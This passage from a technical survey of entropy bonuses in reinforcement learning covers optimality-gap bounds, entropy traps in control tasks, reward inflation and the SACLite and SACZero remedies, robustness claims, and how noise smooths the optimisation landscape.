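where r_max is the largest absolute reward. The constant c is the KL divergence of the limiting optimal policy from the reference, averaged over the states that policy visits and divided by 1 − γ. With a uniform reference, c is at most log|A|/(1 − γ). To obtain a bound on J, divide the right-hand side by 1 − γ once more.

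Müller and Cayci also prove a lower bound with the same exponential factor e^(−Δ/λ) but a different power of λ, so no sharper analysis could improve the exponent. The two-action and 1,000-action examples both have Δ = 1. At small weights, their losses are close to e^(−1/λ) and 999e^(−1/λ) respectively. The extra bad actions increase the constant but leave the exponent unchanged, so the weight must be smaller to bring the loss down to the same level.

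The proof treats the maximisers at different weights λ as points on one path. Let t = 1/λ and let π_t be the maximiser at weight λ, so the path starts at the reference policy when t = 0 and approaches an optimal policy as t grows.

1. A change of variables makes the problem almost linear. Instead of a policy, consider the share of discounted time that the agent spends on each pair of state and action. The return is a linear function of these shares, and the entropy penalty is a convex one.

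2. At the maximum of a linear function minus a convex penalty, their slopes balance. Following this balance as t changes shows that π_t moves exactly as it would under gradient ascent on the return alone, in continuous time and with distances measured as in the natural policy gradient. Lowering the weight to λ therefore gives the same policy as running this unregularised process for a time 1/λ.

3. Along the path, the logarithm of the probability π_t(a|s) changes at a rate equal to the advantage of action a, meaning how much better it is to take a now and follow π_t afterwards than to follow π_t from the start. In the one-state problem, this is the reward of a minus the average reward of π_t.

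4. The linear bound, applied from every starting state, shows that the values of π_t are within a constant times 1/t of the optimal ones. The advantage of a suboptimal action is therefore at most −Δ + c/t. Summing this rate from time 1 to time t gives −Δ(t − 1) + c log t, so the action's probability is at most t^c e^(−Δ(t−1)).

5. A policy loses return only through suboptimal actions. Its total loss in J is the average shortfall of the actions it takes, divided by 1 − γ, so the loss shrinks at the same exponential rate as their probabilities.

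The argument requires that every policy giving all actions positive probability also visits every state. Otherwise, the path would not determine the policy in states the agent never reaches.

### How the exponential and linear bounds fit together

The linear bound holds for all tasks at once, while the exponential rate describes one fixed task as the weight λ shrinks. If the task can be chosen to suit each λ, the loss can be proportional to λ. With two actions whose rewards differ by x, the loss is x/(1 + e^(x/λ)). It is largest when x is about 1.28λ, where it equals 0.28λ, or 40% of the linear bound. The loss is lower when x is much smaller, because the worse action gives up little reward, or much larger, because the policy rarely chooses that action. With 1,000 actions, only one of them good, the worst choice of x gives a loss of 64% of the bound. The linear bound therefore can't be improved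 much without knowing something about the rewards.

The exponential bound is informative only when the weight is small. For two actions and λ = 0.1, it is 0.0012, well below the linear bound of 0.07. For 1,000 actions at the same weight, it is about 2,000, even though the loss cannot exceed 1, and it becomes tighter than the linear bound only when λ is below about 0.04.

Long problems are worse in this respect. Suppose an agent with four actions and γ = 0.99 can collect a reward of 1 at its next step, or waste one step first. Wasting the step lowers the discounted return by only 0.01, so Δ is at most 0.01. If every state has a single optimal action, c is about 139, and the exponential factor overcomes the power of λ only when λ is below about 0.000006. The true loss may start to fall exponentially at much larger weights, but at the weights people use in practice, the linear bound is usually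 the more useful guarantee.

The loss can also be small when Δ is small. With three actions worth 1, 0.99 and 0, a weight of 0.1 leaves the policy choosing almost evenly between the first two. Choosing the second instead of the first loses only 0.01, so the total loss is about 0.005. Δ determines how small the weight must be before the last errors become rare, but those errors may barely reduce the return. The next section covers the case where the loss is large because entropy collected over many steps outweighs a large difference in reward.

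The exponential rate is specific to entropy. For a single decision, the best policy gives a bad action the probability p at which the penalty's slope balances the action's shortfall divided by λ. The slope of the entropy penalty is log p plus a constant, so p falls exponentially in 1/λ. A logarithmic barrier, which penalises −log p, has a slope of −1/p, so p is roughly λ divided by the shortfall. Müller and Cayci prove that for a family of stronger penalties, including this one, the gap shrinks only as a power of λ. Entropy penalises low probabilities less severely, so a policy can abandon an action almost completely. Labbi and colleagues nevertheless argue that some other penalties offer a better overall trade-off because they require fewer samples to optimise.

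### Which optimal policy remains in the limit

If several policies share the highest return, the bonus also determines which one the maximisers approach as the weight goes to zero. In a one-state problem, the softmax gives tied actions equal probability at every weight, so the limiting policy chooses uniformly among the best actions. In problems with many steps, the limit is the optimal policy with the largest discounted total of action entropy. Müller and Cayci prove this for finite problems, as do Jhaveri and colleagues, with both results stated in terms of the smallest KL penalty instead of the largest entropy.

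Maximising the total does not always mean choosing evenly among tied actions. Suppose γ = 0.9 and two first moves are equally good for the task. One leads to a state where two actions remain tied at every later step, and the other to a state where only one action is ever optimal. The move to the first state adds 9 log 2 of discounted future entropy, so the limiting policy chooses it 2⁹ = 512 times as often as the other. Müller and Cayci describe the limit for a uniform reference as uniform over the optimal actions in each state, which is correct for one-state problems but not in general.

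Jhaveri and colleagues demonstrate the difference on a problem with three states, two actions and γ = 0.9. They trained policies at ever smaller weights with soft Q-learning, which estimates soft values from samples. In one state with two optimal actions, the policies ended up putting almost all their probability on one of them, and Jhaveri and colleagues describe the other as filtered out. Strictly, the less favoured action keeps a probability of at least 1/513 in the limit, because with two actions and this discount factor the future entropy after one choice can exceed that after the other by at most 9 log 2.

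They also propose treating tied actions equally by computing soft values with one weight and then applying the softmax with a larger one, for example λ² for the values and λ for the softmax. The entropy bonuses then change the values by an amount proportional to λ². The softmax divides this change by λ, so its effect still vanishes as λ goes to zero. With finitely many actions and a uniform reference, the resulting policies approach one that chooses evenly among the optimal actions in every state. Both limits have the same expected return, and so the same optimality gap, but the return can vary more from run to run under one than the other.

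## When entropy collected along the way outweighs the task

In the two-door example, the agent chose the right door because it led to four harmless actions, even though the reward behind the left door was slightly better. This effect is stronger when the better route demands precision. An action-entropy bonus is small in a state where only a narrow range of actions works, and largest in a state where every action does equally well or equally badly. Because soft values include these later bonuses, an agent can learn to steer towards states where its choices no longer matter, including states where it has already failed.

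The exact solution for a single decision gives the size of this effect. Suppose that every action in an interval of width w leads to a value Q, and that all other actions are ruinous. The best policy under the bonus spreads evenly over the interval, and the soft value of the state is Q + λ log w. Making the interval ten times narrower lowers the soft value by λ log 10 ≈ 2.3λ, whatever the task reward. If the interval is ten times narrower at every step and γ = 0.99, the discounted loss totals about 230λ for each dimension of the action.

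### A precise route and an easy one

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small problem in which this difference determines the outcome. Actions are numbers between −1 and 1, the entropy weight is 1 and γ is 0.99. A first action below zero leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 receives a reward of 1, and any other receives −20. In the bad state, every action receives −1. The episode ends after the second action.

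| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Best task reward | 1 | −1 |
| Width of the interval of best actions | 0.2 | 2 |
| Entropy of a uniform choice over that interval | −1.61 | 0.69 |
| Soft value | −0.61 | −0.31 |

The good state gives 2 more task reward than the bad state but 2.30 less entropy, so the bad state has the higher soft value. After discounting by one step, the two values are −0.603 and −0.304, and their order is unchanged.

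The exact maximiser of L chooses between the two halves of the action range by a softmax. It goes to the bad state 57% of the time and has an expected return of about −0.15, compared with 0.99 for the best policy. When Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC) on the problem, it did worse and went to the bad state in almost every episode. SAC's policy is a Gaussian squashed into the action range. The Gaussian has to be much narrower than the safe interval to keep its tails away from the penalty of 20, which lowers the good state's soft value to about −1.70 after discounting, compared with −0.49 for the bad state. Zhang and colleagues also trained proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Without an entropy bonus, PPO learned to go to the good state.

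The bad state has the higher soft value only when the entropy weight λ is above 2/log 10 ≈ 0.87. At λ = 0.2, the exact maximiser would choose it about once in 2,000 episodes. Zhang and colleagues show that a designer can rebuild the trap at any positive weight, either by scaling the rewards with the weight or by making the bad state less bad. The second method limits the lost reward. With λ = 0.2 and a reward of 1 in the good state, the bad state has the higher soft value only if its reward is above 0.54, so choosing it loses at most 0.46.

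### The bifurcation construction

Zhang and colleagues turn the example into a general theorem by adding states to an existing decision problem with continuous actions. They choose any state s and insert an extra state, a gate, between s and each state s′ that can follow it. At the gate, actions in one interval lead to s′, and actions in a second interval end the episode. The designer chooses the widths of the two intervals and the reward for ending the episode. Passing the gate earns a reward of (1 − γ)V(s′), which makes up for the extra step of discounting.

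Two facts make the construction work. First, any policy that gives every action positive probability is the softmax of some set of action values, namely λ log π(a|s) plus a constant. Second, the soft value of a gate is

λ log( w₁ exp(Q₁/λ) + w₂ exp(Q₂/λ) ),

where w₁ and w₂ are the widths of the intervals and Q₁ and Q₂ are the values of passing and ending. By adjusting the widths and the reward for ending, the designer can give this expression any value. Wide gates after bad actions and narrow gates after good ones can therefore make the policy that maximises L follow almost any chosen distribution at s, without changing the soft value of s or the policy elsewhere. An agent that maximises the return alone passes through every gate and is unaffected by its width.

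When the construction is applied to every state, the policy that maximises L can have the return of the worst policy in the original problem, while the best achievable return stays the same. Zhang and colleagues stress that the objective itself causes this, not poor exploration or too little data.

The theorem's claim about arbitrary distributions holds only where different actions lead to different states. Each gate belongs to a next state, so two actions that lead to the same next state pass through the same gate. If they also earn the same reward, the policy that maximises L gives them equal probability, whatever the designer does.

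A worst-case construction of this kind also does not show how often such traps occur. The designer builds the problem to defeat a weight chosen in advance, and this takes exponentially growing precision. To hide an advantage of D in task value with a single gate, the gate after the good action must be narrower than the gate after the bad one by a factor of e^(D/λ). At λ = 0.2, this factor is about 150 for D = 1 and about 5 × 10²¹ for D = 10. The corollary therefore does not contradict the linear bound, because a problem with finitely many actions would need a number of actions comparable to this factor.

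Long tasks do not need such extreme gates, because modest precision requirements add up over many steps. At λ = 0.2, fifty consecutive steps that each require ten times more precision than the alternative reduce soft value by about 23, before discounting. Balancing a fast vehicle or an aircraft is plausibly a task of this kind.

### Six control tasks

To test whether the effect matters in practice, Zhang and colleagues compared SAC at a fixed entropy weight of 0.2 with PPO at a weight of zero on six simulated control tasks, using five random seeds. PPO's learning curves finished higher on three tasks that need continuous precise correction: keeping a fast vehicle on a curved path, flying a quadrotor along a line, and making a four-legged robot walk. SAC's finished higher on the other three: Acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing up and balance; Obstacle2D, where the agent must get round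 a wall; and Hopper, where a one-legged robot must hop forward.

The contrast is sharpest for the quadrotor. SAC learned quickly when the agent controlled only total thrust and pitch, but failed in every run when it had to set the speeds of all four rotors, a task on which PPO succeeded. Each added action dimension that needs precision lowers the soft value of controlled flight. This may explain part of the difference, although the four-rotor task is also harder in other ways.

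Zhang and colleagues also trained a second critic on SAC's data, without entropy in its targets. In one state where the vehicle was about to leave the path, the soft critic gave high values to a broad region of actions, and SAC drove further off course. The plain critic gave its highest values to a small region of actions that steered the vehicle back while braking, and PPO chose an action in that region. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the plain critic predicts task reward assuming that SAC's noisy policy continues afterwards, so the action it values most is not necessarily the best one for a precise controller.

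The same distortion helped on the other three tasks. In Obstacle2D, the agent earns reward for approaching the goal, 500 for reaching it and −200 for hitting the wall in between. PPO moved up to the wall and stayed there as its Gaussian narrowed. The entropy bonus kept SAC's policy wide enough to find the ends of the wall, and SAC's return averaged 502. In Hopper, SAC leaned forward into a risky posture, which later led to faster hopping. The plain critic assigned this posture a lower value than safer ones.

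Comparing SAC with PPO does not isolate the effect of the entropy bonus, because SAC reuses old data and PPO does not, and SAC's learning rate on the vehicle task was about three times as high. Comparisons between versions of SAC are better evidence. Automatic weight tuning raised SAC's mean return from −2004 to −1552 on the vehicle and lowered it from −475 to −667 on the quadrotor, and SAC stayed below PPO on both. SAC-AdaEnt, a variant that switches to the plain critic in states where the two critics disagree, reached −1250 on the vehicle and −248 on the quadrotor. These gains fit the prediction, but the standard deviations on the vehicle task were 868 for SAC and 725 for the variant, so with five seeds the difference could be chance.

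### Bonuses that stop when the episode ends

Entropy can also outweigh the task when no state requires more precision than another. In a task with a natural end, the agent collects the bonus at every step until the episode finishes, so a positive bonus rewards it for delaying the end. Yu and colleagues call this reward inflation.

They demonstrate it on a chain of five nodes. The agent starts at the left end and receives a penalty of 0.05 for every step until it reaches the right end, where the episode finishes. Actions between −1 and 0.8 move it left and the rest move it right. At a weight of 0.2, a uniform policy receives a bonus of 0.2 × log 2 ≈ 0.14 per step, for a net gain of about 0.09 after the penalty. Moving right reliably would require actions from an interval of width 0.2, where the entropy is −1.61. The agent would then lose about 0.37 per step, counting the penalty and the negative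 bonus, and all rewards would stop when it reached the right end.

A uniform policy moves right one time in ten and would need over 9,000 steps on average to reach the end by chance. Yu and colleagues cut each episode off after 50 steps, but the value estimates still included returns expected beyond the cutoff. Over nine seeds, SAC with a fixed weight of 0.2 made hardly any progress, and its value estimates kept rising as they included ever more future bonuses. With automatic weight tuning, SAC eventually solved the task every time, but it needed more experience than either of the remedies described below.

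For finite action sets, entropy is never negative, so the bonus always favours longer episodes. For continuous actions, whether it favours longer or shorter episodes depends on the units of the actions. If the actions in the chain ran from −0.1 to 0.1 instead, a uniform policy would have an entropy of −1.61 and a bonus of −0.32 per step, which would favour finishing quickly. In a task that never ends, a change of units adds the same constant to L for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Yu and colleagues confirmed that the problem disappeared when they removed the end state from the chain and let the agent stay at the right-hand node.

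The effect is easier to see in a two-legged robot walking across rough ground. Covering the whole course earns a total reward of 300, while falling subtracts 100 and ends the episode. Yu and colleagues started SAC with an entropy weight of 1 and let it tune the weight automatically. After about a million training steps, the robot began doing the splits and staying in place, which kept most episodes going to the limit of 1,600 steps. The entropy bonuses had faded by about 1.2 million steps, but at 2 million the robot still had trouble leaving the posture.

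The penalty for falling also gave the agent a reason to stay still, so the bonus was not the only cause of the splits. But versions of SAC without the inflated bonus faced the same penalty and recovered quickly, which suggests that the bonus prolonged the behaviour. The case also shows that a small final entropy weight does not guarantee a small loss in final return, since a policy can settle into poor behaviour while the weight is high.

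### Removing or centring the entropy reward

Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. SACLite removes entropy from the critic's targets but keeps it in the policy update, so it is a version of the update-only method described earlier. SACZero keeps entropy in the targets but subtracts its running average, so the bonus is zero on average and the agent no longer gains simply by surviving longer.

The remedies give different results on Zhang and colleagues' problem. Both routes take two steps, so SACZero subtracts the same amount from each and still favours the bad state. SACLite compares task values of 1 and −1. At a weight of 1, the ideal update-only policy goes to the bad state 12% of the time instead of 57%, and its expected return is 0.75. It still loses some return because its first choice is random, but it no longer counts the entropy available later.

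Both remedies solved the chain, and both did better than SAC on the walker. SACLite also outperformed SACZero on a harder version of the walker with pits and stairs. Yu and colleagues ran a broader comparison with nine seeds per task. Reward inflation should not matter in four robot-arm tasks that never end, yet SAC did much worse than SACLite at pushing a box and at picking one up. Yu and colleagues suggest two causes. As the weight falls during training, the average bonus keeps changing, so the critic has a moving target. The bonus may also hide differences in task reward between states. SACZero removes only the first problem. It matched SACLite at pushing, which suggests that the moving target was the cause there. It did worse than SACLite at picking up and at sliding a puck, which suggests that the bonus was hiding reward differences in those tasks.

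The gains were uneven on other tasks. On four standard running and hopping tasks, the three methods performed about the same, and SACZero beat SAC on only one. On eight DeepMind Control Suite tasks, SACLite was much better on three and about equal on the rest. In six navigation tasks with a safety constraint, SAC learned more slowly, and in the two that involved pushing an object, it still violated the constraint too often at the end of training. Yu and colleagues tested only SAC with continuous actions, and they offer no theory of why entropy in the update alone should be enough.

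The strongest later support comes from games with discrete actions. In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) removed entropy from the critic of discrete SAC but kept automatic weight tuning in the policy update. Over 20 Atari games and five seeds, this greatly improved on the standard version. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player 1, the modified version averaged 0.92 over the middle half of the results, compared with 0.78 for DQN, a standard value-based method, and 0.68 for PPO. The change also helped on 20 other console games with many more actions. When they removed entropy from the policy update too, the score fell to about zero, which shows that, at least in this algorithm, only the policy update needed the bonus.

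With a fixed weight tuned separately for each game, however, SAC could perform well with or without entropy in the critic, so much of the harm seems to come from combining a soft critic with automatic tuning. The theorem that Asad and colleagues prove for finite problems doesn't explain the improvement either. Its error bound includes a term proportional to the difference between the weights in the critic and the policy update, so the bound is tightest when those weights are equal. But the bound applies to error in soft value, and a policy further from the best soft value can still have a higher return.

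Results are more mixed when agents learn from both new experience and previously recorded data. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, recommend starting without entropy in the value targets and then checking whether that works best in each environment. They kept entropy in the targets for locomotion but removed it for maze navigation, dexterous hand tasks and learning from images. *EXPO* (2025) reports that entropy in the value targets can help when the recorded dataset is small and the agent has to explore more. Bonuses for reaching uncertain states should be most useful in such cases.

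Two other studies offer less direct evidence. In one test in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), SAC trained without an entropy bonus for 100,000 decisions, after which one branch switched on automatic entropy tuning. That branch had a lower mean return on both tasks (170 against 212 and 11 against 25), but the spread between runs was large enough to account for the difference. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) trained critics on rewards summed over several steps, with an entropy bonus at every step. An earlier study had found these repeated bonuses destabilising, but Kleuker and colleagues got better results than with standard SAC, most clearly in continuous control. Entropy in the critic is therefore not always harmful, although they did not test the same critics without it.

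### Whether entropy buys robustness

Defenders of the entropy reward can accept that it lowers the return on the training task but argue that the loss is worthwhile, because a policy that has learned many ways to do a task can still succeed when a change in the world blocks one of them. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) formalise this idea in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*.

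Their first theorem shows that, at a weight of 1, L equals the policy's lowest return when an adversary can alter the rewards within a certain budget. Maximising L therefore maximises this worst-case return. Up to a constant, the adversary's best move is to lower the reward of each action by log π(a|s), which reduces the reward most for the actions the policy is most likely to choose. With four actions, a policy that chooses one action with probability 0.97 loses 1.36 more on that action than a uniform policy does.

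A second theorem covers changes to the transitions, such as a heavier load or a displaced target, but requires a different training reward. For a task of T steps with positive rewards r, the agent has to train on (log r)/T plus the entropy of the next state. Computing that entropy requires knowledge of the transitions unless they are equally noisy everywhere. The resulting objective gives a lower bound on the worst-case return. Eysenbach and Levine state that the guarantee does not cover the reward on which the agent trains. The set of changes it covers grows with the entropy of the policy, so useful protection needs a fairly large weight on entropy, and the optimality gap is also largest at such weights.

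In their experiments, the entropy bonus made policies more robust. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the most damaging displacement of the hole. Policies trained with and without the bonus almost always succeeded when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the policy trained with the bonus still worked, and beyond that both failed. In another test, they moved a puck partway through an episode. All the policies did well without this disturbance, but only the one trained with the largest entropy weight coped with the larger shifts. When they changed the masses of simulated robots, a large entropy weight did at least as well, over five seeds, as two methods designed for robustness.

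In a navigation task with penalised regions near the start, the entropy-trained policy moved precisely beside those regions and more randomly later. When a new wall appeared on the later part of the route, this policy often found a way round. Adding constant noise to an ordinary policy also got it past the wall, but made it enter the penalised regions.

These results support random policies, but they do not establish that the entropy reward is necessary, because several of the comparisons were with TD3, which learns a deterministic policy. Yu and colleagues repeated a version of the navigation test with SACLite, which keeps a random policy but leaves entropy out of the critic. After the new wall appeared, SACLite averaged a return of 9.68 over 500 episodes and SAC averaged 9.46. The best possible return without the wall was about 10.3. SACLite also performed well under adversarial changes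 to the reward. On this evidence, a designer could keep much of the robustness without rewarding the agent for reaching states where it can act more randomly.

The benefit may not require a bonus at the end of training. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO to control two chaotic systems, with five initial entropy weights and ten runs at each. They lowered every weight to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the policies finished training on the return alone. They then tested the policies with noise added to the observations, which had not been present in training. On the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection, policies trained with a larger initial weight lost less performance under noise. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable waves,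 the loss shrank as the initial weight rose to an intermediate value, then grew again at the largest.

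## How the bonuses make gradient ascent easier

An entropy bonus that has faded by the end of training can still affect which policy the training finds. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, point out that it can do this only by changing either the shape of the learning objective or the quality of the gradient estimates. A better-shaped objective helps even a learner that knows the exact gradient. Better estimates matter when the learner has only a few sampled histories and most contain no reward.

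### A gridworld with exact gradients

To study the shape of the objective without sampling noise, Ahmed and colleagues used a 5-by-5 grid, small enough to compute the gradient exactly. The agent starts in the top left corner and has a tabular softmax policy over four actions. Always going down leads to the best reward, in one corner, while always going right leads to a smaller reward in another, where gradient ascent can get stuck. Even with exact gradients, plain gradient ascent ended at a suboptimal policy from about 25% of random starting points. When they added action entropy to the reward and lowered its weight during training, the share fell to zero.

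The trap is a nearly flat region of the objective, not a strict local maximum. The gradient for an action's score is proportional to the action's probability, so once the policy has almost abandoned "down", the gradient does very little to raise that action's score again. But the gradient does not reach zero. A softmax policy with finite scores gives every action some probability and reaches every square, so the gradient could be zero only if no action anywhere improved on the policy's average, which is true only of an optimal policy. A finite run cannot show whether such a learner is stuck for good or only extremely slow.

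To examine the landscape around a solution θ, Ahmed and colleagues drew many random directions d and evaluated the objective f a small distance α away on both sides. Up to small errors,

f(θ + αd) − f(θ − αd) = 2α ∇f(θ)·d

f(θ + αd) + f(θ − αd) − 2f(θ) = α² dᵀHd,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The first line measures the slope along d and the second measures the curvature. If f falls on both sides in every direction, θ is probably a local maximum. If f barely changes, θ lies on a plateau.

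At the poor solution in the gridworld, the slope of the objective was negligible and every curvature was slightly negative. A straight line through parameter space from the poor solution to the good one crossed a deep valley in the objective. Adding entropy to the objective made many directions from the poor solution lead uphill. When Ahmed and colleagues also forced some randomness into the policies along the line, the valley disappeared and the path became smooth, in some cases rising all the way.

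The method tests random directions, so it misses the uphill ones when there are many parameters and few directions lead uphill. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on an artificial function with 10,000 parameters and found that noisy gradient steps also missed the uphill directions unless the noise was small.

### Robots that benefit and one that does not

Ahmed and colleagues then trained simulated robots with Gaussian policies. They controlled the entropy directly by fixing the standard deviation σ by hand, instead of using a bonus. They measured performance with the noise switched off, so the results show how noise during training affects the mean action the policy learns, excluding any return lost by acting noisily afterwards.

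On Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged walker, policies trained with more noise learned faster and reached final rewards two to eight times those of policies trained at σ = 0.1. The best learning rate at σ = 1 was ten times the best rate at σ = 0.1. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to curvature, which varied widely during low-noise training on Hopper and much less with more noise. A constant step size has to be small enough for the most sharply curved region the optimiser crosses, so steadier curvature permits larger steps.

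On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, noise barely affected the curvature, and every value of σ led to a similar final reward. The three robots have similar mechanics, and Ahmed and colleagues note that they would have drawn a different conclusion if they had studied only the first two. They ran each setting with five random seeds, which is enough to show the large differences but not to rank similar settings.

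They also re-examined a poor Hopper solution at different noise levels. With no noise, about 85% of directions curved downwards, as they would near a local maximum. At σ = 1, hardly any curvature could be distinguished from sampling error. Noisier actions also make measured returns noisier, so some of that curvature may only have become harder to detect. The stronger evidence is that, at σ = 1, the return rose steadily along a straight line from the poor solution to a good one. Other pairs of solutions had no such path, so noise removes only some obstacles. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* similarly notes that, in finite problems, action entropy adds curvature but generally does not make the objective concave unless its weight is unreasonably large.

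### Noise as a filter on the return

Bolland and colleagues proved in their 2023 paper that the smoothing is an exact identity for one class of policies, deterministic controllers whose action μ_θ(s) is an affine function of the parameters (a weighted sum of them plus a constant).

1. At every time step, replace θ with a fresh draw from a Gaussian centred on θ, with covariance Λ(s).
2. An affine function of a Gaussian variable is itself Gaussian, so the resulting action has mean μ_θ(s) and covariance ∇μ_θ(s)ᵀ Λ(s) ∇μ_θ(s).
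3. The expected return of the perturbed deterministic controller is therefore the return of a Gaussian policy with that mean and covariance.

The converse also holds if the covariance does not depend on θ and no component of the action is fixed by the others. Training such a Gaussian policy then amounts to training a deterministic one on a filtered version of its return. The filter differs from an ordinary blur of the return curve because it changes the parameters at every step instead of once per episode. The two are the same when an episode is a single decision.

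In policy-gradient training, lowering the variance of a Gaussian policy over time does the same thing as optimisation by continuation, an older method for functions with many peaks. The optimiser first climbs a heavily smoothed version of the function, then uses the result as the starting point on a less smoothed version, and so on until no smoothing remains. Bolland and colleagues extend the argument to entropy bonuses by treating the bonus as a soft lower limit on the variance that loosens as the bonus is given less weight.

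A single decision shows the effect. Suppose the action is a number a and the reward has two bumps:

r(a) = exp(−(a − 2)²/2) + 0.6 exp(−(a + 2)²/2).

Without noise, a learner that starts near −2 stays on the lower bump and earns 0.6. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ widens both bumps by a factor of √(1 + σ²) and lowers them by the same factor.

| σ | Best mean action | Expected reward there | Position of the second peak |
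|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.42 | none |
| 1.5 | 1.74 | 0.59 | none |
| 1 | 1.95 | 0.72 | −1.84 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 |

A learner that starts at −2 with σ = 3 moves its mean to 0.78, the only peak. As σ falls, the peak moves right and the learner follows it. The second peak reappears when σ drops below about 1.24, but by then the learner has crossed the valley. The noise must eventually be removed because it lowers the return. At σ = 1.5, the best policy's mean action alone would earn 0.97, but with noise the policy earns 0.59, slightly less than the poor solution earns without noise.

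The same filter can also remove the peak the learner should find. If the taller bump were a tenth as wide, noise of σ = 1 would lower it from 1 to 0.10, while the broad bump would fall only from 0.6 to 0.42. The learner would then stay on the broad bump as σ fell to 0 and end at 0.6. Accordingly, Bolland and colleagues do not claim that continuation always reaches the best policy. Their identity holds for neural networks only as a first-order approximation, and they leave discrete actions to later work.

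Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) analyse this trade-off in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* using the heat equation, which describes how temperature evens out over time. The average of the action value Q(s, a) under a Gaussian policy solves this equation, with the mean action as position and the variance as time. Averaging removes fine detail first. Noise with σ = 0.5 reduces a ripple of frequency 2 to 61% of its height and practically erases one of frequency 20. This matters most in chaotic systems, where the return of a deterministic policy can be so jagged that it has no gradient, while the return averaged over noise still has one.

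Lowering the variance corresponds to running the heat equation backwards, an ill-posed problem because small errors grow without limit. Wang and colleagues found that training a simulated hopper to stand failed both with too little noise, which left the landscape rough, and with too much, which removed the optimum. They say that in quadrotor control, the good policies form a narrow spike that the filter flattens. This is a second reason, besides the distorted soft values described earlier, that noise can hurt on tasks that need precision.

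They also prove that, with Q held fixed, a Gaussian policy with positive variance is never a strict local maximum of this average. Unless the landscape is flat, some nearby policy with less variance does better. In real training Q changes along with the policy, but the result suggests why a bonus can be useful. Maximising the return alone tends to remove the noise that smooths the landscape, possibly before the learner has left a poor region. An entropy bonus slows the loss of that noise.

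### A corridor with almost no signal

The importance of noise in gradient estimates is less clear. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) found in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* that the estimates in deep policy-gradient algorithms correlate poorly with the true gradient. Ahmed and colleagues observe that these algorithms still perform well, and infer that noise may not be the main obstacle. Bolland and colleagues, however, constructed a problem in which noise is the only obstacle.

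An agent starts at the left end of a corridor of 15 tiles. Each action moves it one tile in the chosen direction with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves it in place. The only reward is 100 for reaching the last tile, and the discount factor is 0.99. The policy has one parameter θ, the probability of choosing right. The return has a single maximum at θ = 1. Bolland and colleagues report that neither entropy bonus moves this maximum, though the action bonus does shift it slightly because the slope of the entropy is infinite at θ = 1. At the weight they used, the shift is too small to matter. All three objectives therefore meet the earlier criteria of coherence and pseudoconcavity, so those criteria give no reason to add a bonus.

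The learner, however, estimates the gradient with REINFORCE from 8 histories of 100 steps. If none of them reaches the last tile, every reward is zero and so is the estimate. Under the transition rule, about half of all histories reach the last tile at θ = 0.7. At θ = 0.5 about 1.7% do, so roughly 87% of batches contain no reward. At θ = 0.3 fewer than one history in 10,000 does, and the learner would need more than a thousand updates on average to see a reward. The estimate is still correct on average, because the rare successes produce large steps, but a learner with a limited budget may never see a success.

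The bonuses give the learner a signal on every step. At θ = 0.3, the action bonus is 1.20 for going right and 0.36 for going left, so on average its gradient estimate raises θ. The state bonus rewards reaching tiles that this policy rarely visits, which are the ones further right. With either bonus, θ rises until the histories start to include the target.

### Efficiency and attraction

Bolland and colleagues turn this into two criteria. Let d̂ be the estimated gradient of L, computed from one batch of histories. A bonus is δ-efficient if, at almost every θ in the region of interest,

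P(⟨d̂, ∇L(θ)⟩ > 0) ≥ δ.

In words, a small step along the estimate raises the learning objective with probability at least δ. A zero estimate counts as a failure.

The second criterion concerns what happens after the bonus has taken over. Bonuses are usually easier to climb than sparse task rewards, so the learner may drift towards θ_int, the parameters that maximise the bonus alone. A bonus is δ-attractive if some ball centred on θ†, the maximiser of L, contains θ_int and if, almost everywhere in that ball,

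P(⟨d̂, ∇J(π_θ)⟩ > 0) ≥ δ.

When δ is large, most steps from θ_int also raise the task return, and a learner that drifts there can go on to θ†.

In the corridor, both probabilities are the chance that the estimate is positive. Bolland and colleagues estimated this chance by simulation and found that both bonuses were more efficient than the return alone, and that which bonus was better depended on θ. The action bonus alone is highest at θ = 0.5, so its attraction depends on values of θ from 0.5 to 1. Attraction is probably weakest just above 0.5, where the bonus pulls θ back towards 0.5 and most batches still contain no reward.

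The two criteria have to be considered together, because a designer can make almost any bonus look efficient by giving it a very large weight. L then consists almost entirely of the bonus and is easy to raise. Only attraction measures whether raising L also helps with the task. Both criteria measure how often a step helps, but not by how much. Bolland and colleagues defended this in the 2024 version, arguing that many algorithms rescale or clip their steps anyway.

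The criteria also explain some results with neural networks. Bolland and colleagues repeated their MiniGrid experiments without the penalty for moving, so that only the target gave a reward. In most of the seven mazes, all three objectives led to good policies, and training on the return alone gave the best ones. In an empty 16-by-16 room and in the largest of the mazes with walls to cross, only the state bonus led to good policies. In these two mazes, gradient steps on L with the state bonus usually raised L from the start but seldom raised the return at first. After some training they raised the return too, as attraction requires. The action bonus made the agent's moves more random, but this was apparently not enough to reach a distant target.

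### Whether the bonuses explore

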